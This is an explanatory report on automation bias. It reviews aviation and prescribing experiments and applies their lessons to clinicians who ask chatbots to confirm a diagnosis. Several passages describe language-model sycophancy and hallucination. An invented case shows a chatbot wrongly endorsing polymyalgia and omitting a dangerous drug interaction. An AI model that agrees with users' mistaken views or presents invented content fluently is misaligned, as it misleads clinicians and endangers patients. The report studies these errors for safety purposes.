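# Automation bias and clinicians who ask language models for confirmation

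## What automation bias is, and how asking a chatbot differs from receiving an alert

Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists first described it in aviation, where flight computers had taken over much of the navigating and watching for faults. The term has since spread to medicine, where software reads electrocardiograms, marks suspicious areas on mammograms and warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Software that gives clinicians alerts, readings or recommendations about a patient is called clinical decision support. Most of its output is correct. Automation bias concerns the cases in which the software is wrong or fails to give a warning, and the person using it does not find out.

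Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, differ from older aids in that a doctor can type in a case and ask anything about it. A doctor who already has a tentative answer may ask the model to check or endorse it. Such a question is a confirmation-seeking query. It is hard to judge whether these queries lead to the same errors as the older aids unless we first separate several ideas that the literature often conflates.

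### Four ways to misuse an aid

In *Automation*, her final report on a series of experiments for NASA, the psychologist Skitka divided the errors of automation bias into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not point it out, as when a writer leaves "form" where "from" belongs because the spelling checker did not underline it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite available evidence against it, as when a driver follows the satnav into a closed road.

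That driver may never have looked for a sign, or may have seen one and trusted the satnav anyway. The difference matters for prevention. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which some people made commission errors even though they had looked at all the information they needed to avoid them. Advice to "always check" would not have helped those people much.

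Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it is usually right, as when parents whose baby monitor has never failed stop going upstairs to look. It describes a person's attention, and it can last for months without leading to an error. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found it when people were doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Challen, Denny and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), list the end of a shift as another risky condition.

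People also make the opposite error, under-reliance, which is ignoring or rejecting an aid's advice when it is correct. For example, a family might stay in bed through a real fire because toast has set off the smoke alarm so often. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A measure that reduces over-reliance by making clinicians suspicious of everything may cause under-reliance instead.

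### Automation bias, confirmation bias and anchoring

A doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis after consulting a machine may be showing confirmation bias or anchoring rather than automation bias. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. It starts from the doctor's own opinion and can occur without a machine. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one has seen or given, which may be the machine's suggestion or the doctor's own guess.

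Researchers separate these habits by what they count. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. As their measure of automation bias they counted the cases in which an expert who had been right alone gave way to a wrong suggestion. For anchoring they discuss a common measure called the weight of advice:

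weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. If the AI estimate is also 40%, the formula divides by zero. The measure therefore can't be used when the two estimates match, and asking a chatbot for confirmation encourages such a match.

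Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2025), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, use the term "false confirmation" for cases where the expert and the machine agree on something false. They consider these errors exceedingly difficult to detect, which is plausible because no disagreement prompts a second look. In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) also describes two other errors. In a "false conflict" error, a clinician who was right gives way to a wrong AI, which is a commission error in the terms used here. In a "true conflict" error, a clinician who was wrong does not heed a correct AI, which is under-reliance.

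Researchers don't agree on how to classify false confirmation. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, treat it as a trigger of confirmation bias. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, also uses the term confirmation bias when it warns that clinicians may scrutinise an output less if it matches their suspicion. Challen and colleagues describe nearly the same situation, in which a busy clinician stops considering alternatives once a usually predictable system agrees, but they call it automation complacency. Both probably contribute, and an observer can rarely tell them apart in a single decision. The observer can, however, record whether the clinician accepted a wrong endorsement without checking it. Such acceptance fits the definition of a commission error, whatever the motives behind it.

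### Why a language model can be fluent, wrong and agreeable

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It builds a reply by repeating that prediction, each time using the user's question and the words it has already produced. A false sentence can be as probable as a true one, and can read just as well. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, reports that models still invent facts and citations, usually called hallucinations, despite recent improvements. It also warns that users trust incorrect outputs because the wording is fluent and confident.

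Older aids gave little reasoning for their advice, whereas a chatbot usually explains its answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies two ways in which chatbot advice differs from conventional automated advice. Its fluent explanations make it more credible, and the same model can advise on almost any subject. *Black Box Warning*, an early article on infectious-disease consultation, predicted that clinicians would overlook content the chatbot had invented and make commission errors, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient with a cryptococcal (fungal) infection.

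Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. It probably comes from a later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the ratings can reward agreement at the expense of accuracy. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives this explanation and cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four tasks. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* defines sycophancy more broadly, including replies that conform to a user's emotional state, such as a fear of surgery, as well as to stated opinions.

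A language model can hallucinate in reply to a neutral question, but a sycophantic error depends on the user having shown an opinion, so it may disappear when the question is reworded. The model's sycophancy and the user's automation bias can reinforce each other. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a possible loop in which a clinician's mistaken diagnosis steers the model to a wrong answer, and the confident answer then seems to validate the clinician. In a related effect, called content steering, the model includes the clinician's diagnoses or plans in what it presents as its own analysis.

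### A cockpit monitor, a prescribing alert and a chatbot

In Skitka's flight simulation, participants used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. The screen also showed four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, a monitoring aid displayed a message and recommended an action, and the participant pressed a button. Participants knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid could be wrong. Because the gauges were always visible, participants could check a message with little more than a glance.

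The prescribing software that Lyell and colleagues built for their experiment checked each drug order after the user entered it. If the order triggered an alert, the software showed details of the supposed error and a link to a standard drug reference. The user then either removed the drug or gave a reason for overriding the alert and prescribed it anyway. Checking the alert took more effort because the user had to open the reference and compare it with the patient's history.

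A clinician who asks a chatbot does more before getting a response than one who receives an alert. The clinician decides that the case is worth a question, chooses which facts to type and words the question. The model then composes a reply from that text. The clinician can accept the reply, question it, or check it by going back to the patient's record, ordering a test or finding a guideline.

| | Cockpit monitor | Prescribing alert | Chatbot |
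|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange? | The aid, on detecting an event | The software, once the user has entered an order | The clinician, with a question |
| Has the user already formed a view? | Usually not | Yes, in choosing the drug | Sometimes; always in a confirmation-seeking query |
| Does the output depend on that view? | No | Only on the order, whatever the reasons for it | It can, because the wording of the question is part of the input |
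| What does silence mean? | The aid has detected no event | The order has triggered no warning | A reply always comes, but a topic may be missing from it |

A chatbot's agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence when its answer depends on what the doctor told it. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated an AI prediction and their own information as statistically independent when they were not. A chatbot that has just read the doctor's suspected diagnosis is even less independent. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* raises the same concern about patients, because models are highly sensitive to how a user frames the input and may reinforce a mistaken self-diagnosis when they should correct it.

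The other large difference is what a user can infer when the system doesn't mention a problem. The maker of a cockpit monitor or a prescribing system can list the events it covers, and a careful user can learn the list, although users do not always get one. Lyell and colleagues, for example, did not tell their participants which types of error the system would check for. A chatbot has no such list. If a reply about a patient's symptoms doesn't mention drug interactions, there may be none, the model may have omitted them, or the clinician may not have typed in the drugs, and the reply looks complete in all three cases.

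### An invented case

A family doctor sees a 71-year-old woman who has had aching, stiff shoulders and hips for a week. A blood test shows inflammation. The doctor suspects polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition of older people that steroids relieve quickly, then types a summary into a chatbot and asks, "Does this fit?"

The patient also takes simvastatin for her cholesterol. Twelve days ago a colleague put her on a two-week course of clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a chest infection. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and the combination can damage muscle, as it has here. The chest infection accounts for the inflammation. A test for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, would point to the real cause.

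The chatbot replies that the age, the stiffness and the blood test all fit polymyalgia, and it gives a starting dose of steroid. The doctor makes a commission error if they prescribe the steroid because of that reply, without testing for creatine kinase. It would also be a commission error if a high creatine kinase result were already in the patient's record and the doctor disregarded it because the reply was so clear.

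The omission error is the failure to notice the drug interaction, which the reply left out. Even if the woman did have polymyalgia, she should not be taking those two drugs together, and a doctor who took the reply as a full review of the case would leave her on both. Here, one paragraph of free text produced both errors, whereas in the flight simulation Skitka could assign them to separate events.

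A prescribing system that covered this pair of drugs would have displayed an alert when the colleague ordered the clarithromycin, whatever diagnosis anyone had in mind. Whether the chatbot raises the problem depends largely on whether the doctor typed in the drug list. A doctor who suspects polymyalgia may type only the findings that seem relevant to it, in which case confirmation bias has shaped the exchange before the model replies. If the reply did mention muscle damage from the drugs and the doctor dismissed it, the error would be under-reliance.

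### The test for a reproduced finding

People make mistakes without aids too. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, medical students missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of the scenarios where they knew they had no alerts. If the researchers had looked only at scenarios with a faulty alert system, they would have blamed the software for many errors the students would have made anyway.

This report therefore counts a classic finding as reproduced with language models only if people make more errors with the aid than without it on cases where its advice is wrong or leaves out something important. Total scores can hide this effect, because an aid that is usually right can raise the total while doing harm in the few cases where it fails. The unaided people may be a separate group or the same people working on comparable cases without the aid.

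Commission errors are hard to compare with those of an unaided group because nobody can obey a message that never appeared, which is why Skitka had no such comparison. Lyell and colleagues solved this problem by counting how often a safe drug was withheld, which can happen with or without a false alert. The same method works for a chatbot. Suppose that 100 doctors all suspect polymyalgia in the invented patient, and that 50 of them receive the model's wrong endorsement. If 30 doctors in each half prescribe steroids without the creatine kinase test, the endorsement has done no measurable harm, although 30 doctors accepted it. If 40 do so with the model and 30 without, the endorsement's effect is ten extra errors. The doctors were wrong before they asked, so the endorsement does harm by stopping some of them from reconsidering.

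Much of the older literature does not meet this standard. The systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Studies that count how often people abandon a right answer after seeing wrong advice have a milder form of the same weakness, because some people change their minds on a second look even without advice.

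## Flight-simulation experiments on following and missing what the computer says

In Skitka's main experiment, students with and without an aid faced the same events, so their omission errors can be compared. The experiment also shows how an aid can improve people's overall performance while causing errors they rarely make on their own.

### The main experiment

Eighty undergraduates took part, half of them with the monitoring aid. Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. The joystick task ran throughout and needed the most attention. Skitka describes 100 events during the flights that required students to press a button. In 22 of them, the aircraft passed a marker on the map, and the student pressed a button that stood for a radio call. In 56, a single gauge entered its red zone. In the other 22, three gauges did so together, and the student had to press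 a reset button. If the student did nothing for ten seconds, the gauges returned to normal, so a miss had no visible consequence.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. A wrong directive might be to press a different button when three gauges were red. Students in the aided group knew that the aid, unlike the gauges, could be wrong. The table shows the average results per student.

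| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Followed, of the 6 wrong directives | 3.92 (65%) | No directives to follow |
| Correct, of the 88 other events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed more than thirteen times as many of the unannounced events as students without it. An event counted as missed only if the student pressed nothing, because pressing even a wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. This lenient rule probably explains why the unaided students missed only 3% of the unannounced events but got 18% of the other 88 wrong. The rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

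Commission errors were even more common. Of the 39 students in that analysis, all but one followed at least one wrong directive, and 18 followed five or six. At one point the NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, which is probably a mistake, since an average of 2.44 misses works out to 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives error rates of 41% for unannounced events and 65% for false prompts, which match the averages in the table.

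Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. Judging from the figures, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, because only the aided students could make commission errors. If the rates stayed the same, the aid would stop improving their overall score once it failed on about one event in five, though people would probably behave differently with such a poor aid. The calculation also treats all events as equally serious, but missing one engine fire could matter more than making many radio calls on time.

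When Skitka asked the students afterwards how reliable the aid had been, they underestimated it, which counts against the explanation that they trusted it too much. On average, they estimated that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives had been correct. The true figure was 94% for both. Three of the 40 students called the aid completely reliable, but even they estimated that it had sometimes failed.

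Some of the students' other answers did correlate with their errors. The belief that the aid let them offload responsibility had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The belief that the aid made their responses more accurate had correlations of 0.44 and 0.59. A student can think that an aid fails one time in five and still leave the monitoring to it. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

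The NASA report contradicts itself on whether the more trusting students made more errors. Skitka's text associates higher perceived reliability with fewer errors, but her table shows fewer errors among students who thought the aid gave wrong directives more often. The table is more plausible. If it is right, differences in trust help explain why some students made more errors than others, even though the group as a whole did not overrate the aid.

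### A second person, and three kinds of instruction

Aviation Today describes another possible explanation: people treat the computer as a member of the team. People often put in less effort in a group than they would alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Airliners carry two pilots, so the question for aviation was whether a second person would catch the errors or add to the loafing. Two people have more chances to notice a red gauge, but in an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

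Her second experiment had 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In each pair the pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons, and both students were responsible for watching the display. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, in place of a real co-pilot's other duties. Over four flights, the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

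The crews received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they must. The rest also had to check, and the experimenters taught them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

On average the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives (54%). Pairs did no better than students working alone on either measure. Neither the word "Verify" nor the instruction that crews must check made a difference. Crews who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for crews who only had to check and 3.84 for crews with the ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported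 the same pattern in their journal article on the experiment.

The training worked for only one kind of error, plausibly because the appearance of a directive can remind a trained student to look at the gauges. An unannounced event comes with no reminder, so the student has to keep scanning the display while steering. Even the commission errors fell only to 43%. AI-literacy training for doctors is also based on the idea that people who know about an error will avoid it.

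All the crews in this experiment had the aid, so the results show how well the remedies worked, but not how many of the remaining errors the crews would have made without the aid.

### Not looking, or looking and believing the computer

Skitka also asked why people follow a computer's wrong directives. They may not look at the gauges, which she calls "short-circuited analysis", or they may look and believe the computer anyway, which she calls "discounting". A more prominent gauge could help people who do not look but would do little for those who see it and disregard it.

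To find out which explanation was right, Skitka wrote problems that showed people the contrary evidence directly. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer showed a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off. The gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. After answering questions to confirm they understood this, the students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the problem. In each version, they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were (90%, 80% or 50%) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

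Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Each source was the more reliable one equally often, so a student who cared only about reliability would average about zero. The students averaged 0.01. Most chose the more reliable source, and they showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Individual scores, however, clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

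In two similar studies, only one source called for action. Sixty-nine students imagined a car whose computer reported an overheating engine while the gauges looked normal, or the reverse, and chose between stopping and driving home. Another 61 imagined a nuclear power station and decided whether to shut down the reactor. Again, neither group preferred the computer overall, with averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

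The students did prefer action. In the reactor problem, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. Their preference also depended on the risks. It was stronger when leaving the reactor running might release radiation, and in the car problem it appeared in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one.

This makes the flight simulations harder to interpret, as Skitka recognised. When the aid was wrong, it directed students to act, while the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing or take a different action. Some of the commission errors may therefore come from a general preference for action. A medical study has the same weakness if the machine wrongly recommends a treatment when the right decision is to wait.

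Skitka concluded from the three studies that people make commission errors because they fail to look for other evidence. The scenarios support this only indirectly, because they show that students can weigh a computer against a gauge when both readings are on the page with percentages attached and the students have no other task. The same students might still discount a gauge during a busy flight. Lyell and colleagues also mention commission errors by people who had viewed all the information they needed, which a failure to look can't explain.

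### Professional pilots

Skitka's students had only ten minutes of practice before the main experiment, so their errors might be weak evidence about trained pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

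Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing for the flight, the pilots received a reminder that five indicators besides the engine warning system could show an engine fire. During the flight, the warning system falsely indicated a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, these pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

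These pilots knew the right rule and did not apply it, which is a reason not to judge a safeguard by asking professionals what they would do. Without a comparison group, however, the engine shutdowns do not show how much difference the automation made. The same article mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. The article does not report the number of crews or whether shutting down the engine was a mistake.

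Mosier and colleagues also tested whether making pilots answer for their performance would reduce their errors, and found no significant effect. But when they reanalyzed the data afterwards, they found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, takes this as a sign that accountability encourages more careful analysis. Conscientious pilots may instead be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Since imposing accountability had no significant effect, this explanation is at least as likely. The result also suggests that a manager could not produce the same benefit simply by announcing that pilots would be held responsible.

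When pilots explained why they had shut down the engine, they said they remembered several other indicators confirming the fire, but none of these had been present. The researchers called this phantom memory. A pilot's sincere report of having checked is therefore poor evidence that the check took place, and the same may be true of a doctor who recalls comparing a computer's advice with the patient's record.

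Mosier argues that experience can contribute to this problem. An experienced pilot knows which signs normally accompany an engine fire and may therefore see the signs they expect. The phantom memories fit this argument but do not prove it. A direct test would compare pilots with different amounts of experience on the same false alarm.

Mosier (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, found that the errors and the phantom memories of the engine fire persisted in professional two-pilot crews. Neither training about automation bias nor prompts to verify had any effect. A crew's results on a control flight and the importance of the event best predicted its performance. According to Skitka, no pilots flew alone in this simulation, so the comparison between crews and individuals depends on earlier experiments.

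It is unclear why training reduced commission errors among students but not among professionals. The professionals may already have known what the training taught, or their working habits may have been harder to change. The student result is evidence that these errors can be reduced, but it is weak evidence that a short course will change what experienced staff do at work.

### An explanation based on attention

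Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed these findings alongside the earlier research on complacency and argued that both complacency and automation bias depend on how people divide their attention.

In their model, a person begins with some tendency to monitor an aid less closely than they should. The strength of this tendency depends partly on the person's attitude to automation and partly on how reliable and consistent the aid has been. When other tasks need attention, the person shifts it away from the work the aid covers. They may look at the gauges less often, or look at them without properly taking in what they show. The second lapse would explain how someone can view all the necessary information and still make a commission error.

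The aid is usually right, so nothing bad happens, and each success encourages the person to pay a little less attention. This process is called learned carelessness. If the aid then misses a problem, the person lacks the information to notice it and makes an omission error. If the aid gives wrong advice, the same lack of information leads to a commission error. When the person does notice a failure, they watch more closely.

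The model predicts more errors when people are busy, and some evidence from aviation supports this. In an experiment Mosier describes, pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit information that was sometimes contradictory. When the indicators conflicted, pilots generally took longer and checked more of them. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Time pressure did more harm when the information was contradictory.

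Other results are harder to explain by a shift in attention. Skitka's students steered no better with the aid than without it, although one would expect their steering to improve if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. Students with the aid also found the work just as difficult and reported just as much effort. Perhaps they saved too little attention to affect their steering, or perhaps they did not use what they saved. Lyell and colleagues also found that, with prescribing alerts, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased automation bias errors.

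Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts are as much at risk as novices. Expertise helps people understand a gauge they are attending to, but it does not guarantee that they attend to it. The pilot studies partly support this conclusion. They show that professionals make these errors, but they do not compare professionals and students on the same task, so they cannot show whether expertise reduces the number of errors.

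According to the model, simple practice should not help much either, and practice with a reliable aid could make matters worse, because a pilot who sees many correct warnings learns not to check. Practice that includes noticeable failures should be more useful. Yet Skitka's students already believed that the aid failed more often than it did, and they still missed 41% of the events that it did not announce. Believing in general that an aid is fallible seems to affect attention much less than the model might suggest. Perhaps only a failure with an obvious consequence has a strong effect, and in her simulation a missed gauge just returned to normal.

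Parasuraman and Manzey also state that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the results for the professional crews and for the instruction to verify, but it is a little too pessimistic about the students. Students who were taught about automation bias made about a third fewer commission errors than those who received ordinary training.

### From the simulator to real flights

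Researchers still use simulations to study imperfect aids. For example, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated task in which people avoid drone collisions. When researchers plant a failure, they know the right response and can give the same event to people without an aid, a comparison that real flights rarely allow. Skitka could therefore attribute the extra omission errors to the presence of the aid and not to the difficulty of the events.

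The error rates do not transfer to airliners. In the main experiment, the aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour of flying. Mosier describes modern cockpit systems as so reliable that the information they show is almost perfectly accurate, provided the displays agree. Rarer failures might make pilots less watchful, as the attention model predicts, but real danger, strict procedures and years of training might have the opposite effect. We cannot tell from the simulations which influence is stronger.

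Checking is also harder in a real cockpit than in Skitka's simulation, where a glance at the gauges was enough. A pilot in cloud may be unable to see the ground and have only the instruments to check against one another. Some of the data needed may be on another screen or mean different things in different modes. According to Mosier, designers have made this worse by simplifying displays until they look easy to understand at a glance, although the systems behind them still need careful analysis.

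The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 shows how such a display can mislead pilots. Mosier cites the French inquiry and quotes an account by Billings, a researcher at NASA. In Billings's account, the pilots probably meant the aircraft to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but appear to have used a different mode, in which the setting "−33" produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings looked much alike on the controls. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate and hit a mountain several miles short of the airport.

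Unlike the aid in the planted failures, the automation in this accident worked correctly and carried out the setting the crew had entered. The crash is closer to an omission error than to a clear commission error, because the crew did not follow wrong advice but seem not to have noticed that the mode did not match their plan. One accident cannot show how often crews make this mistake and correct it in time. But it does show a danger that Skitka's experiments left out, since her aid's errors never depended on what the student had entered. At Strasbourg, the crew's own input made the automation's response dangerous, and a user's input can make a chatbot's reply dangerous in the same way.

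## Clinical alerts and computer-read tests, in experiments and on the wards

Skitka measured the harm of a faulty aid by comparing students who used it with students who faced the same events without an aid. Lyell and colleagues made the same comparison with prescribing alerts and added a third condition in which the alerts always worked. Their 120 participants were in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia and would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Only seven had any training in electronic prescribing.

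### The prescribing experiment

Each student worked through nine invented cases, each with a short patient history and a list of drugs to prescribe. One drug on every list was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The software included a standard drug reference, and the students were told to leave out any drug that seemed to be a mistake.

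In three cases the alerts were correct. In another three, the dangerous drug triggered no alert and a safe drug triggered a false one. In the remaining three, the students knew the alerts were off. Lyell and colleagues also varied the workload. One case in each group of three was short, with three drugs on the list. Another was short but included an interruption, during which the student had to find some facts and calculate a dose. The third was long, with eight drugs and more of the patient's history to compare them with.

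| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed the dangerous drug (omission errors)** | **49.1%** | **8.3%** | **77.8%** |
| Short case | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Short case with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Long case | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| **Withheld a safe drug (commission errors)** | **7.4%** | **5.3%** | **64.3%** |
| Short case | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
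| Short case with interruption | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Long case | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors that students made on their own. With faulty alerts, students missed the dangerous drug 29 percentage points more often than with no alerts, and they withheld the safe drug in nearly two-thirds of cases. Students therefore showed both kinds of automation bias when compared with unaided prescribing. Prescribing errors of all kinds rose by about 70% per case with faulty alerts. The paper's figure of 86.6% is higher because it compares total counts from unequal numbers of cases (356 with faulty alerts and 324 with none).

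Whether such a system does more good than harm depends on how it fails. If the error rates stayed the same, students would make fewer omission errors with the alerts than without them even if the alerts missed the dangerous drug in more than half of cases. But false alerts in only about 4% of cases would be enough to make students withhold safe drugs more often than they did unaided, because unaided students rarely made that error. Adding the two kinds of error together would be misleading, because withholding a useful drug is often less serious than giving a lethal one.

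The design probably raised the error rates. Students were told beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. A student who believed this had good reason to follow most alerts, but an alert was as likely to be false as true.

Every faulty case also combined a missing alert with a false one. Students who removed the flagged drug may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking, so the false alert may have caused some of the omission errors. To separate the two effects, researchers would need cases with a missing alert and no false one.

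### What the students checked

The software recorded which drug references the students opened and for how long. A later analysis of these records, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), covers the short and long cases without interruptions. In cases where students opened a reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references with no alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct alerts. Fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous drug with faulty alerts than with no alerts, which means some relied on the absence of a warning instead of looking the drug up.

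Opening the reference reduced errors but often did not prevent them. Among students who opened the reference for the safe drug after a false alert, 45.9% still withheld the drug, although the reference contradicted the alert. With faulty alerts, 46% missed the dangerous drug despite opening the page that described the problem, compared with 35% when there were no alerts. Students who resisted the false alerts spent 30% of their time reading, compared with 24% for those who followed them. Reading longer may have helped, or better students may have read more.

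A common safeguard is to put a link to the evidence beside the advice. Given these results, a logged click on the link is a poor sign that the doctor compared that evidence with the patient's record.

### The workload prediction

The prescribing experiment did not support the prediction from aviation that busy people show more automation bias. When the alerts were faulty, the interruption made almost no difference to omission errors, and students made slightly fewer of these errors in the long cases than in the short ones.

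Lyell and colleagues suspected that the long cases were not hard enough, because students without alerts missed about half of the dangerous drugs in both the long and the short cases. But according to the later analysis, students found the long cases significantly more demanding. It also cites a finding that students who made omission errors had experienced a lower mental load than those who did not, which fits better with students saving effort than with students being overloaded.

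The test of interruptions was weaker. Students were interrupted only while viewing drug information, and the analysis left out the 62 cases in which the interruption was never triggered. Of these, 36 had no alerts and only four had faulty alerts. The researchers therefore probably excluded some of the least careful work, and more of it from the cases without alerts than from those with faulty alerts. Interrupted students could also see their half-finished orders on the screen, which made it easy to resume.

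Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system less well when the task was more complex. The easy version had gauges with marked danger zones. In the hard version, people saw raw numbers and had to remember the safe limits for four types of reading. This made each check harder, whereas a longer list of drugs adds more checks without making any one drug harder to look up. Perhaps the difficulty of a check matters more than the amount of other work. If so, clinicians would be more likely to miss a chatbot's errors, since a paragraph of clinical reasoning is harder to check than one drug.

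### General practitioners who changed their prescriptions

Lyell's students received a list of drugs that someone else had chosen. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes an experiment closer to the situation of a doctor who already has an answer. Twenty-six British general practitioners each read 20 prescribing cases online. For each case, they typed in a prescription, saw a simulated program's advice and could then change their answer. The advice was right in 70% of cases and wrong in the rest.

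| First answer | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 (45.2%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 (36.5%) |
| Wrong | Right | 68 (13.1%) |
| Right | Wrong | 27 (5.2%) |

The doctors improved overall, from 50.4% correct to 58.3%. But they also changed 27 prescriptions from right to wrong, which Goddard calls negative consultations. Fifteen of the 26 doctors made at least one such change.

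The rate of 5.2% is low because it counts all 520 cases, including those where the advice was right. The advice was wrong in 156 cases, and doctors abandoned a right answer in 27 of these, or 17%. That figure still understates how persuasive the advice was, because a doctor who was already wrong had no right answer to abandon. If about half of the doctors' first answers in these 156 cases were right, as they were overall, they abandoned about 34% of their right answers.

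How often an aid is wrong matters when comparing studies. Goddard's review of the earlier literature found four studies in which people changed from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of cases, but the papers did not discuss how reliable the aids were. An aid that is wrong twice as often gives people twice as many chances to follow its wrong advice, so a rate of 6% could come from very trusting doctors using an aid that is rarely wrong or from sceptical doctors using one that is often wrong.

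The general practitioners seem to have had little ability to tell good advice from bad. By the same rough estimate, they adopted right advice in 38% of the cases where they had been wrong. Goddard's own test supports this, since 72% of the 95 changes that made an answer better or worse were improvements, about the share expected if doctors followed right and wrong advice equally readily.

Whether doctors changed an answer depended more on their confidence in it than on the difficulty of the case. Among doctors who changed any answers, initial confidence averaged 3.76 on a six-point scale for the answers they changed and 4.5 for those they kept. Doctors changed answers slightly more often in the hard cases, but the difference was not significant, and the number of changes from right to wrong did not clearly differ. Doctors with more years of practice changed fewer answers, although Goddard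 could not show that they made fewer changes from right to wrong.

Distrusting the program gave the doctors limited protection. Four said afterwards that it was unreliable, yet each had changed two to four answers, and two had changed a right answer to a wrong one at least once. A low opinion of their aid had not stopped Skitka's students from using it either.

Goddard did not ask a comparison group to reconsider their prescriptions unaided, so some of the 27 changes might have happened without any advice. The scoring was also a little circular, because if a doctor first named the right drug without a dose and then adopted a wrong dose from the program, Goddard marked the first answer as correct. The sample was small and unusual too. A mailing company emailed invitations to 3,005 doctors, of whom 119 opened them and 23 clicked through to the study.

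The most important gap for confirmation-seeking queries is the 190 cases where the doctor was wrong both times. In some of them, the program's output may have supported the doctor's mistake, and counting changed answers cannot detect any resulting harm.

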